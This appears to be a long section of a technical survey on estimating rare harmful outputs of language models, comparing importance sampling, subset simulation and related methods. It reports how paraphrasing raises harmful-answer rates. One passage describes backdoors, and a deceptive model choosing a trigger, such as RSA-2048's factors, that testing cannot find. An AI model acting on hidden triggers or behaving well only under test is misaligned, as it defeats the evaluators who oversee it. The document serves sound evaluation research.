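Importance sampling requires the original model's probability for every token of a text generated by another model, called the proposal. Building the proposal usually requires the original model's weights too. A developer has both the probabilities and the weights, but an outside evaluator of a commercial model often has neither, and would need a method that uses only the responses, such as RareTrap. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues can also work from responses alone, if the evaluator can sample each prompt many times.

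A more serious objection, which applies even to developers, is that the altered model may almost never produce some kinds of failure. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice as direct instructions once in a million outputs and inside a fictional story once in 100,000, for a total failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The altered model gives direct instructions half the time and almost never writes the story. Nearly every run of importance sampling will then produce an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, less than a tenth of the true rate. Extrapolation along a path between the two models would track the rate of direct instructions and could give the same wrong estimate.

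The problem would not be visible in the samples. All the observed failures would be direct instructions with similar weights, so the proposal would pass the usual check for uneven weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the observed weights whether a proposal covers failures it has not produced. Subset simulation has the same weakness when its early levels lead away from the main failure region.

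With importance sampling, the evaluator can partly guard against a bad proposal by drawing a fixed share of complete outputs from the original model and calculating the weights for the combined distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so even a useless proposal needs at most about ten times as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision. Blending the models token by token gives a much weaker guarantee, because a limit of 10 on each token's ratio still allows a weight of 10⁵⁰ after 50 tokens. Even with 10% of complete outputs drawn from the original model, the evaluator would find the fictional stories only in that share, and would need about a million samples in total to expect one. Extrapolation has no comparable correction, because drawing more samples from the altered models only fits the same line more precisely.

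## Whether harmful behaviour gives a graded signal before it appears

All the staged methods rely on some sign of failure before it happens, and Iterative Unalignment needs a similar signal to train its proposal model. A bridge usually bends before it breaks, but when a language model refuses the same request a thousand times, it is much less clear that some refusals were closer to an answer than others.

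### A trigger made of three tokens

Suppose a prompt has three positions, each equally likely to hold any of 1,000 tokens, and the model fails only if all three tokens match a fixed trigger. The failure rate is 1/1,000³, or 10⁻⁹.

With a yes-or-no score, subset simulation does no better than plain sampling here, just as with the 17 coin tosses.

Now let the score be the number of tokens that match. The failure rate becomes a product of three larger probabilities:

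| Step | Probability | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| At least one match | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 33,000 |
| At least two matches, given at least one | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 100,000 |
| Three matches, given at least two | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 |

The three steps take about 433,000 samples, and the combined error is √3 × 10%, or 17%. Plain sampling would need about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ samples to match that, 77,000 times as many. The prompts are equally discrete in both versions, so the whole saving comes from the score. (The calculation assumes independent samples at each step, which local moves can only approximate.)

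In *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis*, Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2022) tested their version of subset simulation on a similar problem. They estimated the probability of at least four successes in 25 trials, each with a success rate of one in 1,000, which is 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. Their method needed about 82,000 evaluations for an error of 15%, while plain sampling would need 3.6 billion for the same error.

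But counting matches requires knowing the trigger. An evaluator who doesn't know it has to work from the model's responses, which help only if the model responds noticeably differently to prompts with two matching tokens than to prompts with none.

### What ties do to the estimate

A score with only a few possible values also causes a subtler problem. Suppose 60 of 1,000 samples score above the threshold and another 90 score exactly at it. All 150 belong to the next level, so its true share is about 15%, but standard subset simulation counts it as 10%. After four such levels, the estimate is 1.5⁴, or about five, times too low. (The algorithm keeps only 40 of the 90 tied samples as seeds. This overrepresents the higher scorers and offsets some of the error, until local moves restore the right proportions.)

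The error can be much larger. Chan and colleagues ran the standard algorithm 1,000 times on a score with seven possible values and a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. On average, the estimates were 97.8% too low. In most levels, exactly 10% of cases scored better than the worst case in the level. About half of samples of 1,000 will therefore contain fewer than 100 such cases, and the new threshold then equals the old one. When this happens, the algorithm multiplies its estimate by 10% without making progress. The runs used 7,222 evaluations on average instead of the usual 4,600, which suggests two or three wasted levels per run. In a second version, only one case in 600 could take one of the steps, and the algorithm never finished.

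Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, showed that the usual splitting estimate is not consistent when scores tie, so drawing more samples does not remove the error. Walter studied the version that replaces only the worst sample at each step and multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. He gave three unbiased corrections:

- **Require a strictly better score.** If r of the N samples tie for worst, replace them all and multiply the estimate by 1 − r/N.
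- **Allow replacements to tie.** Count how many times, r, each score comes up before the samples move past it, and multiply by (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r).
- **Break ties at random.** Attach a random number to each score, use it to order tied samples, and keep the usual formula.

The strict rule needs the fewest draws, but it is very noisy when few samples can improve and can give an estimate of zero. Allowing ties takes more draws and gives a more precise estimate. Random tie-breaking is slightly less precise than allowing ties, but its error follows a known formula.

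Walter tested them on a logic puzzle with 75 true-or-false variables and 325 conditions. A random assignment satisfies all the conditions with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁰. The score was the number of conditions satisfied. With the rule that allows ties, about 170,000 samples gave an error of 18%. An older method, which converts the problem to a continuous score, did worse with a similar number of samples. Its error was 33%, compared with the 12% that theory predicted, because the conversion made it harder to draw good samples at each level.

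Chan and colleagues correct for ties by counting the share of samples that actually pass each threshold. If a new threshold includes the whole level, their algorithm requires a strictly better score. If too few samples pass, it keeps drawing until enough do, typically 50. This reduced the bias in their first test from 97.8% to 3.5%. The second test, with the one-in-600 step, took about 45,000 evaluations. On the three-token trigger, the same rule would need about 217,000 independent samples for an error of 24%.

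None of these corrections can create a graded signal where the score lacks one. With a yes-or-no score for the trigger, Chan and colleagues' algorithm would have to draw 50 billion samples to collect its 50 failures. They saw the same effect in a test where the score was exactly zero in 99.9% of cases, and the algorithm performed about as well as plain sampling.

RareTrap does not correct for ties. Eshra and colleagues note that ties can occur because different lists of numbers can produce the same prompt, and different prompts can produce responses of the same length. The bias is probably small for response length, since few responses of several hundred tokens will have exactly the same length, and the estimates agreed with plain sampling where Eshra and colleagues compared them. Many responses also tie at the generation limit, but these all count as failures. RareTrap would be much less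 reliable with a judge that gives only five grades.

### Thresholds that jump

RareTrap's thresholds give some direct evidence on whether a graded signal precedes failure. For OLMo-3-7B with prompts from its own embeddings, the thresholds were 479, 992 and 20,000 tokens. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 with the Qwen3-0.6B prompts, they were 637, 1,267 and 20,000 tokens, and at least three quarters of the newly accepted responses in the last level reached the limit. The newly accepted responses in OLMo's last level varied more in length, with a median of 4,159 tokens and a middle half ranging from 1,077 to 19,739.

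A jump in the thresholds is a problem only when very few samples cross it. About 39% of the samples in OLMo's last level were failures, and a share that large is easy to measure.

But these runs are weak evidence on whether longer responses lead towards failure. At the estimated failure rates, the first 1,000 samples would contain about four failures for OLMo and about nine for Nemotron. Those failures had the highest scores, so they became seeds at once. Local moves from them could have filled the last level even if prompts with 900-token responses were no closer to failure than prompts with 50-token responses.

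The two runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 are more informative because the failures were rarer. The thresholds were 492, 1,022, 2,243 and 6,000 tokens in the first run and 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 in the second. If the estimated rates are about right, the chance of starting without any failures was 79% for the first run and 72% for the second. Both runs therefore probably reached the failures through longer and longer responses, which is modest evidence that length gives a graded signal for this model.

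### How judges score refusals and partial answers

Length is a convenient score because every response has one. For dangerous content, the score usually comes from a judge, and many judges return only one of two verdicts. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, HarmBench and JailbreakBench both score responses this way. The consortium wants its scoring to handle partial compliance and mixed responses, but its evaluator also labels each response only as violating or non-violating.

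StrongREJECT is more finely graded. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula for the version that uses a rubric:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness)/2.

Refusal is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The formula allows only nine scores, and every refusal gets exactly 0. If a model refuses 990 times out of 1,000, at least 990 samples tie at 0, so the threshold for the top 10% is also 0.

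A finer scale would not help if the responses fell into two groups. *Behind the Mask* (2025) reports 400 responses from three models to disguised harmful requests, graded on a scale that included partial obedience and partial rejection. All 400 were graded as either full obedience (377) or full refusal (23). The disguise may partly explain this, because a model that doesn't recognise a request as harmful is unlikely to answer only part of it.

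*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) used a different set of requests and a StrongREJECT judge, and often found a group of responses that scored between refusals and harmful answers. Refusals scored below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers scored between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers scored higher.

Even one middle group could save many queries. Suppose one response in 1,000 at least reaches the middle group, and one in 100 of those is harmful, for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. Measuring the two steps separately takes about 110,000 independent samples for an error of 14%, compared with 5 million for plain sampling. However, the saving requires irrelevant answers to be good starting points for harmful ones, which is doubtful. In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, the attacks mainly made refusals rarer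 and did not make the compliant answers much more harmful.

An evaluator could avoid ties by using the probability that a judge assigns to "unsafe", as Wang and colleagues did when they labelled jailbreaks. But this probability measures the judge's confidence. If two clear refusals score 0.001 and 0.002, the difference may reflect only the topic or the wording, and sorting by it would then be little better than breaking ties at random.

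Weighted Ensemble is a more direct test because it uses scores to decide which partial outputs to copy. In the story about the cabinet, Weighted Ensemble did worse than plain sampling when it used the harm score alone. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the score being relatively uninformative early in a story.

The harm score did better elsewhere. Its average estimate for the story about the rhinoceros was within 1% of the reference. For the three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, its average estimates were off by 32%, 46% and 61%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% when activations guided the early checkpoints. These figures are rough because each request had five runs, but they are consistent with harm scores becoming useful late and activations containing some information earlier.

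### Whether a good score already contains the answer

Yang and colleagues make a more general argument against relying on a score. The ideal score for a partial output x is the probability ψ(x) that it will end in failure. This probability is an average over the possible next tokens u:

ψ(x) = Σ M(u | x) ψ(xu),

where xu is the text x followed by u. Calculating ψ exactly therefore means following every possible continuation to its end. For a ten-token output from GPT-2 Small, there are about 10⁴⁷ of them. Before the first token, ψ is simply the failure rate, so anyone who could calculate the ideal score would already have the answer.

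Learning the score from examples is no easier, because ordinary samples rarely contain failures. Learning the twists in sequential Monte Carlo has the same problem. The learned score would also have to distinguish outputs that don't fail by how close they came to failing, and yes-or-no labels contain almost no information about that.

A score can be useful even if it is much worse than the ideal one. Subset simulation uses scores only to sort samples and can measure the probabilities itself, so the scores need to put samples in roughly the right order. In the trigger example, the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 don't measure how rare each step is. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about Weighted Ensemble, whose signal must separate partial outputs with different prospects but need not estimate those prospects accurately. Yang and colleagues' search signal can likewise be something that merely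 tends to accompany failure.

Even a crude score can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the score for the three-token trigger depends only on whether the first token matches. The two steps then have probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, and estimating each with a 10% error takes about 100 million independent samples in total. Plain sampling would need 50 billion, or 500 times as many, for the same overall precision.

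But a score can also do harm, as in the cabinet test. It can even lead the search to the wrong kind of failure. In Breitung's example, the score rises steeply towards a minor failure region, and subset simulation misses the main one. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) tested another adaptive method on the same function, and most runs also underestimated the failure probability at first.

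Something similar could easily happen with text. Suppose the score is the number of offensive words, and the judge counts both violent threats and instructions for making a poison as failures. The score would lead the samples towards threats. If most of the model's failures were politely worded instructions, the run could miss them and still find many failures.

Yang and colleagues' argument therefore rules out calculating a perfect score, but a useful one may still exist, depending on the failure. A story that turns violent probably does so over several sentences, while a single tool call can delete a database without any earlier sign.

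### Triggers designed to give no warning

Some failures may give no warning by design. An attacker can train a model to behave normally unless the prompt contains a secret phrase (a backdoor). The attacker has good reason to keep the model harmless on prompts that almost match the phrase, since a partial reaction could expose the backdoor during testing.

A model that intended to deceive its developers could choose a trigger of its own. On the online forum LessWrong, a former ARC researcher recalls an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder. The model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody is known to have factored. The model could recognise the right factors by multiplying them, but testers cannot produce them. A random 1,024-bit number has roughly one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of being one of the two factors, and a guess with almost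 every digit right would have no effect.

No method solves this problem if the evaluator can see only the responses. If each of the billion possible prompts in the three-token example is equally likely to be the trigger, an evaluator who tries a million different prompts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it. Otherwise, every response is the same as it would be from a model with no trigger, so no calculation on those responses can distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from zero.

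Access to the model's activations might help, because the network has to compare the prompt with the trigger internally. If it checks the three tokens separately, its activations could contain a count of the matches even though its responses do not. A network that compares a cryptographic hash of the prompt with that of the trigger would not produce such a count, since changing one token scrambles the whole hash.

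In the LessWrong post, the former ARC researcher also doubts that low-probability estimation can work for much more ordinary failures. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words as a prompt, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". The researcher considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible, because a response could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways. ARC usually answers that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's own information about the probability. After a year at ARC, the researcher still could not explain what that standard meant.

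Another of the post's examples concerns ARC's idea of splitting a rare event into less rare conditions and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each of these extremes appears in two of 10,000 prompts. The failure rate is 8 × 10⁻¹² if the three properties are independent, but it could be a million times higher if unkind prompts also tend to be untrue and unnecessary.

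This second objection is weaker against staged sampling, which doesn't have to assume independence. An evaluator who can draw more prompts from the right distribution can collect the untrue responses and count how many are also unkind. The ChatGPT example is an appeal to intuition, not a proof, and it may be less hopeless than it looks. The ending has a fixed wording, so a developer could calculate its probability after each sampled response instead of waiting for it to appear, much as Yang and colleagues did for single tokens. Most of the total probability would probably come from a few responses that had already turned threatening, and a graded score could help find them.

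The RSA-2048 trigger gives no such graded signal. Any prompt distribution that people can build today gives the correct factors an astronomically low probability, so even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would be practically zero. According to the post, ARC acknowledges this problem and expects to need a more sophisticated kind of estimation, but nobody has proposed one that works.

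## Whether small changes to a prompt keep its behaviour

Even with a well-chosen score, subset simulation works only if its local moves can turn one high-scoring sample into different ones that also score highly. In engineering, a small change to a load usually has a small effect, so the user only has to find a suitable step size. The smallest change to a text is one token, and that can reverse its meaning. For example, "Is this dose safe for a child?" and "Is this dose fatal for a child?" differ by one word. A paraphrase can also replace nearly every word and still ask for the same thing.

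### Steps that are too small or too large

Generating prompts from continuous numbers, as RareTrap does, doesn't remove this difficulty. In the simplified mapping with one number z and two token slots, every z between −0.5 and 0.5 gives the prompt "B B". A step from 0 to 0.1 leaves the prompt unchanged, while a step from 0 to 0.6 changes it to "B A", with no prompt in between.

The full mapping has 40 slots, and each of its 200 numbers affects all of them. Suppose a move gives each slot a 0.1% chance of changing its token, independently of the others. Then 96% of moves leave the prompt unchanged. If the chance is 2.5%, about 36% of moves change nothing, and the average move replaces one token. At 25%, almost every move changes the prompt, but the average move replaces ten tokens, a quarter of the text.

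Under greedy decoding, the same prompt always gives the same response, so a tester who stores the responses needs a new query only when the text changes. Many small steps can then add up to one larger move without a query at each step. The tester still has to count each repeat as a sample. In the simplified example, "B B" has a probability of 38% and "B A" 15%, so the chain stays longer at "B B". Recording a sample only when the text changes would give improbable prompts too much weight.

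RareTrap's prompts are strings of unrelated characters, with no request that replacing a token could change. Prompts that contain a request are therefore a harder test for local moves.

### Moves that preserve the prompt distribution

A local move must also keep prompts in their correct proportions under the reference prompt distribution D. Let r(x′ | x) be the probability that the move proposes prompt x′ when the current prompt is x. The general Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts x′ with probability

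min(1, [D(x′) r(x | x′)] / [D(x) r(x′ | x)]),

provided that x′ also scores above the current threshold. The factor r(x | x′) is the probability of proposing the return journey. The tester can apply the probability test first and query the model under test only if x′ passes.

**Token swaps** are simplest when D draws every token independently, as in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. If the move picks a random position and draws the replacement from D's distribution for that position, everything in the fraction cancels and only the score test remains. Wu and Hilton instead use gradients to favour tokens that should raise the score. Their version has to calculate gradients at both x and x′, because moving from x′ back to x has a different probability from moving from x to x′.

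Tokens in ordinary language are not independent, so if D is a language model that writes prompts, changing one word also changes the probability of every word after it. Suppose the new word is a tenth as probable as the old one and makes the rest of the sentence a hundred times less probable. With a symmetric proposal, the rule accepts the swap with probability 1/1,000. Most random swaps would produce nonsense and be rejected in this way, without using any queries.

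**Paraphrases** by a separate language model keep the text fluent, but they can be hard to reverse, which lowers the chance of accepting them. Suppose the paraphraser turns a slangy prompt into a particular formal one with probability 10⁻³ and turns the formal one back with probability 10⁻⁷. If both prompts are equally probable under D, the acceptance probability is 10⁻⁴. Accepting every paraphrase would shift the sample towards formal prompts, and the estimate would partly reflect the paraphraser's bias. Paraphrases also keep the topic fixed, so the tester needs another kind of move to change it.

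**Rewriting by the reference model** avoids these calculations. This move cuts the prompt at a random position, and the model that defines D writes a new ending, as Dorman and colleagues do with completions. The probabilities of the old and new endings cancel in the acceptance ratio. If the old prompt has T possible cutting positions and the new one has T′, the new prompt is accepted with probability min(1, T/T′), again only if its score passes.

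| Move | Acceptance probability if the score passes | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a token, drawing from D with independent tokens | 1 | Token frequencies |
| Swap a token symmetrically | min(1, D(x′)/D(x)) | Each prompt's probability under D |
| Paraphrase with another model | The full formula | Probabilities from D and from the paraphraser, in both directions |
| Cut and rewrite with the reference model | min(1, T/T′) | Samples from the reference model |

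The last move is the easiest to apply correctly, but the tester has little control over how much text it changes. This may range from a word or two when the cut is near the end to almost everything when it is near the beginning.

### How much rewording changes the failure rate

Angell and colleagues measured how rewording a request changes the probability of a harmful answer. They asked the language model Grok-3 for 25 paraphrases of each harmful request in StrongREJECT. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four of the requests, leaving 309. They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each version, and found that ordinary rewording could change it by several powers of ten.

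The table gives their estimates for two requests. In each case, the rewording is the most harmful of the 25.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
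| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |

Rewording has a real effect on many requests, although choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the contrast, and the smallest estimates are too low to check by plain sampling. Angell and colleagues drew 100 fresh outputs per prompt for 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the most harmful rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

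Some of the rewordings also changed the request slightly. One original prompt was a request for ways to confront a neighbour and "beat him up without getting caught". Its paraphrase left out the beating but kept the confrontation and the wish to avoid detection. Most of the published paraphrases are closer to their originals, and Angell and colleagues describe the paraphrases as generally equivalent in meaning.

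These results show that a single paraphrase can turn a request that the model almost always refuses into one that it often answers, so subset simulation could reach failures quickly by using paraphrases as its moves. But once a chain has found the dangerous wording, most further paraphrases may take it back below the threshold. How often this happens depends on the typical effect of a paraphrase, which can't be inferred from the worst of 25 paraphrases.

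The correlation between a prompt's score before and after a move would be more useful. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation determines how often a move stays in a level:

| Correlation between old and new scores | Moves that stay in the top 10% | Moves that stay in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 44% |

If the scores of prompts and their edited versions have a correlation of 0.5, 32% of moves would succeed in the first level, which is within the 30% to 50% that Zuev and colleagues recommend. By the third level, only about 50 of 900 moves would succeed. A tester could measure this correlation before a run by scoring a few hundred ordinary prompts and one edited version of each. However, prompts near failure might be more sensitive to edits than ordinary ones.

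### Failures that local moves did not find

Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' cut-and-rewrite moves on five events with known probabilities. Each event was GPT-2 Small producing a particular token somewhere in a ten-token completion. The chains followed a near-ideal search signal based on the token's own probability, the same signal as in Iterative Unalignment. Each estimate used ten chains at each of ten tilt strengths, plus plain samples, totalling 128,000 completions.

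| Target token | True probability | Share of sampled completions with the token | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

The chains found nothing for the three rarest tokens. Iterative Unalignment used slightly less computing time, including training, and produced proposal models that wrote these tokens in 26% to 35% of completions.

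Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros to isolated regions of failure. A completion containing "soDeliveryDate" probably needs an unusual beginning, such as a fragment of code. To reach such a completion from an ordinary story, the chain must rewrite the beginning and then draw the rare token. If the intermediate completions score no better than ordinary ones, nothing keeps the chain near them.

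Another possible cause is that the tilt was too weak. Yang and colleagues used the same ten untuned strengths for every token. Even for "atten", the sampled completions contained the token only about six times as often as plain samples would. With the same sixfold increase, 128,000 completions would contain "iminary" 1.3 times on average, so about a quarter of runs would miss it by chance. Runs would almost certainly miss the two rarest tokens. A stronger tilt might have produced them, or might have left the chains stuck, as it did in some of Dorman and colleagues' experiments.

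In Parulekar and Liu's comparison, the prompt searches that returned zero for the rarest tokens may have had the same problems. For the version with local moves, Wu and Hilton ran 32 chains per target token, and each chain made 1,024 preliminary moves and 2,048 recorded ones. They chose the tilt strength using tokens with rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, so it may also have been too weak for tokens with rates as low as 10⁻⁹.

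How well these one-token moves worked depended heavily on the prompt distribution. On the four-layer model, one distribution consisted of prompts such as "A for American R for Return". There the moves reduced the loss to 0.55, compared with 2.50 for always guessing the same number. On strings of capitalised code words, the loss was 2.30, compared with 2.49, so the moves hardly helped. (These figures include Wu and Hilton's adjustment using known rates.)

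One-token moves work poorly when tokens matter in combination. Suppose a model fails if the last two tokens of a prompt are both "red" or both "blue". Changing one token of "red red" to "blue" gives a prompt that may score no better than any other prompt that doesn't cause a failure. If so, a chain that has to stay above the threshold can't move from one kind of failure to the other.

Using more samples helps if the early levels contain some samples from each region. If a region holds 1% of the first level, a run with 100 seeds starts with one seed there on average, and about 37% of runs start with none. With 1,000 seeds, almost every run starts with at least one. But if the prompts around a region score no better than ordinary prompts, extra samples help no more than they would in plain sampling.

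Larger moves can connect regions that small ones can't. Replacing both tokens at once would link "red red" to "blue blue", if the tester knew to try it. An occasional fresh prompt from D is always a valid candidate, but its chance of landing in a level equals that level's probability, so it is nearly useless in the rarest levels. Dorman and colleagues suggest rewriting the middle of a text and using fine-tuned models to generate proposals.

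They also suggest replica exchange, in which chains with different tilts run side by side and sometimes trade samples. For chains with tilts b₁ and b₂ and current scores s₁ and s₂, the exchange has an acceptance probability of

min(1, e^((b₁ − b₂)(s₂ − s₁))).

The weakly tilted chain can move between regions and pass promising samples to the strongly tilted one. This helps a chain that is stuck in one region, but it doesn't help find a region when there is no signal leading to it at any tilt.

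### When the response is random too

If the model under test decodes randomly, the estimate stays valid as long as each sample keeps the response it first received. Each move proposes a new prompt and draws a new response to it. The probabilities of the old and new responses cancel in the acceptance rule, so the tester doesn't need to know them.

This keeps the method valid but doesn't make it efficient. Suppose every prompt has the same distribution of scores, and one response in 100,000 is a failure. The score of a new response is then unrelated to the score of the old one, however similar the prompts are. In the third level, which has a probability of 0.1%, 900 moves produce about one new sample. Nearly all the other moves repeat their seeds, so the run provides little more information than plain sampling would with the same number of queries.

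The usual error formula can badly understate this problem because it treats separate chains as unrelated. If no move ever succeeded, the first 1,000 responses would shrink to 100 distinct ones after the first threshold, ten after the second and one after the third. For five factors of 0.1, the formula would give an error of 61%. But the run would contain no more information than its first 1,000 samples, whose relative error at a rate of 10⁻⁵ is 1,000%.

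Real models will usually fall between these extremes. If the prompt accounts for half the variation in scores and the random draw for the rest, the correlation between old and new scores can't exceed 0.5, even if the move leaves the prompt unchanged. The table of correlations shows how much this limit hurts the method at rare levels.

The runs by Eshra and colleagues on commercial models, which used random decoding, give some indirect evidence. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, 57 responses reached 20,000 tokens in 3,700 queries, while plain sampling would have produced about one at the estimated failure rate. The prompts found by local moves must therefore have strongly influenced response length, although some of the 57 may be repeated draws from the same few prompts. For GPT-5.4, 33 responses reached the limit in 1,900 queries, compared with about 25 expected from plain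 sampling, so the moves made little difference.

One remedy, available with an open model, is to keep the prompt and the beginning of the response in each move and redraw only the end. Another is to score each prompt by its failure probability, averaged over many responses. This removes much of the noise, but if each score took 500 outputs, the 4,600 scores in the earlier worked example would require 2.3 million outputs. The run would then estimate how many prompts exceed a given failure probability rather than the overall failure rate.

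### What a tester can report

The acceptance rate is more informative for text if the tester separates moves that left the text unchanged, moves that failed the probability test under the prompt distribution, and moves whose score was too low. The tester can then take the moves that changed the text and passed the probability test, and compare the share that stayed in the level with the level's probability. If 20% stayed in a level with a probability of 0.1%, a local move from a high-scoring prompt is 200 times as likely as a fresh prompt to land in the level. If only 0.1% stayed, local moves are no better than fresh prompts.

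The number of distinct prompts in each level shows how much the run relies on copies. When decoding is random, the tester should count distinct responses separately, since one prompt may produce many. Counting how many of the original samples still have descendants also helps, because a level with 500 distinct prompts may cover only one kind of failure if they all descend from the same original sample.

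The correlation along each chain gives the factor c in the error formula, but it reflects only the places the chain visited. The Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, has the same limitation. Dorman and colleagues discarded samples from any tilt for which this statistic exceeded 1.1. Yang and colleagues applied the same rule but warn that chains can pass it without finding a single failure. This can happen when all the chains explore the same harmless region, because their samples will then be similar.

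Independent runs, each with new starting samples, are a stronger check because their spread includes the dependence between chains that the error formula leaves out. Dorman and colleagues instead resampled whole chains to get confidence intervals, and compared the width of those intervals with the change from doubling the chain length. The change was often nearly as large as half the interval's width, so they recommend longer chains rather than more chains, since adding chains would reduce only the random error.

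Splitting a fixed budget of samples among many runs shows how much the estimates vary, but it gives each run fewer seeds, which makes it more likely to miss a small region. Even ten runs can give similar estimates that are all far too low, as with the meatball function. If each run has a 5% chance of reaching the main failure region, there is a 60% chance that all ten miss it.

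## How many queries are really saved, and whether the estimates can be checked

Studies of rare failures report savings in different units, such as queries, outputs drawn after training, or computing time. One way to compare the studies is to ask how many failures plain sampling would have found with the same number of outputs.

### The same budget spent on plain sampling

| Method and case | Failure rate | Outputs used | Failures expected from plain sampling |
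|---|---|---|---|
| RareTrap, OLMo-3-7B | 3.85 × 10⁻³ | 2,800 | 11 |
| Weighted Ensemble, request about illegal goods | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 1,024 | 2.6 |
| RareTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 | 0.9 |
| Weighted Ensemble, cabinet story | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 14,336 | 0.2 |
| GA-AMLS, one rare next token | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 65,536 | 0.002 |
| Iterative Unalignment, one rare token, with training | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 38,749 | 0.001 |

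With 11 failures, plain sampling on OLMo-3-7B would have a relative error of 30%. Under the error formula for subset simulation, the staged run has a relative error of 20% if the correlation factor c is 2, and 34% if the chains never leave their seeds. Staging therefore saves a little over half the queries in the first case and none in the second.

The gain is larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Plain sampling with 3,700 queries would have a 42% chance of finding no failures. The staged run has an error of 27% if c is 2, and plain sampling would need about 59,000 queries to match that, 16 times as many. With stuck chains, the saving is about fivefold. Claude's decoding was random, so the formula may understate the error. Most of RareTrap's results are closer to the OLMo case, since only two of Eshra and colleagues' 40 estimates for open-weight models are below 10⁻³.

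Counting queries also understates the cost when the failure is a very long response. If RareTrap accepted 30% of its moves in the last OLMo level, as it aims to, the longest quarter of the accepted responses alone came to about 1.3 million tokens. A plain run of 2,800 queries would probably produce less than a million, because half of OLMo's ordinary responses are shorter than about 66 tokens. For a developer who pays by the token, staging may have saved nothing at this rate.

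When the number in the last column is low, plain sampling would fail, but the other method may not work either. In the cabinet test, plain sampling would usually find no toxic stories, but the best version of Weighted Ensemble was only 2.16 times as efficient. The figure for GA-AMLS leaves out the sampling of activations, which takes as much computation as about eight million calls to the model. Even eight million plain calls would find only 0.24 failures on average at this rate, so GA-AMLS still has the advantage.

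The methods also differ in the access they need and in how far anyone has checked them.

| Method | Access needed | Lowest rate estimated | Reported saving over plain sampling | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RareTrap | Responses only | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | None stated | Plain sampling, in four cases |
| Weighted Ensemble | Continuing partial outputs; activations for the best results | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16-fold | About a million plain samples |
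| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues | Activations and token probabilities | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 10- to 20-fold | 10,000 plain samples per request, enough for rates down to about 10⁻⁴ |
| GA-AMLS | Final activations and output layer | About 10⁻⁹ | None stated | 4.3 billion plain samples |
| Iterative Unalignment | Weights and token probabilities | About 10⁻⁹ | Median of 5,670-fold in computing time for single tokens rarer than 10⁻⁷ | Next-token probabilities |

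An outside evaluator of a commercial model could not run the method that saves the most queries, and that saving was found on events far simpler than a harmful answer. The method that needs the least access has so far worked mostly at event rates where it saves little.

### Costs outside the query count

Iterative Unalignment uses 38,400 outputs to train a proposal model for a single token, which can cancel the saving for more common events. In one test on GPT-2 Small, Yang and colleagues counted a text as a failure if a profanity classifier scored it above 0.999. To get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, the trained proposal needed 64 outputs and plain sampling needed 34,858. This 545-fold saving leaves out the outputs used for training. If training took 38,400 outputs, as it did for single tokens, it alone used more than plain sampling needed.

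SCARCE and the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues both need labelled examples of failures. An evaluator who collected 100 of them by plain sampling could already estimate the failure rate directly from those samples, with a relative error of 10%. Red-teaming can supply examples much faster, but they may not resemble the failures that occur in ordinary use.

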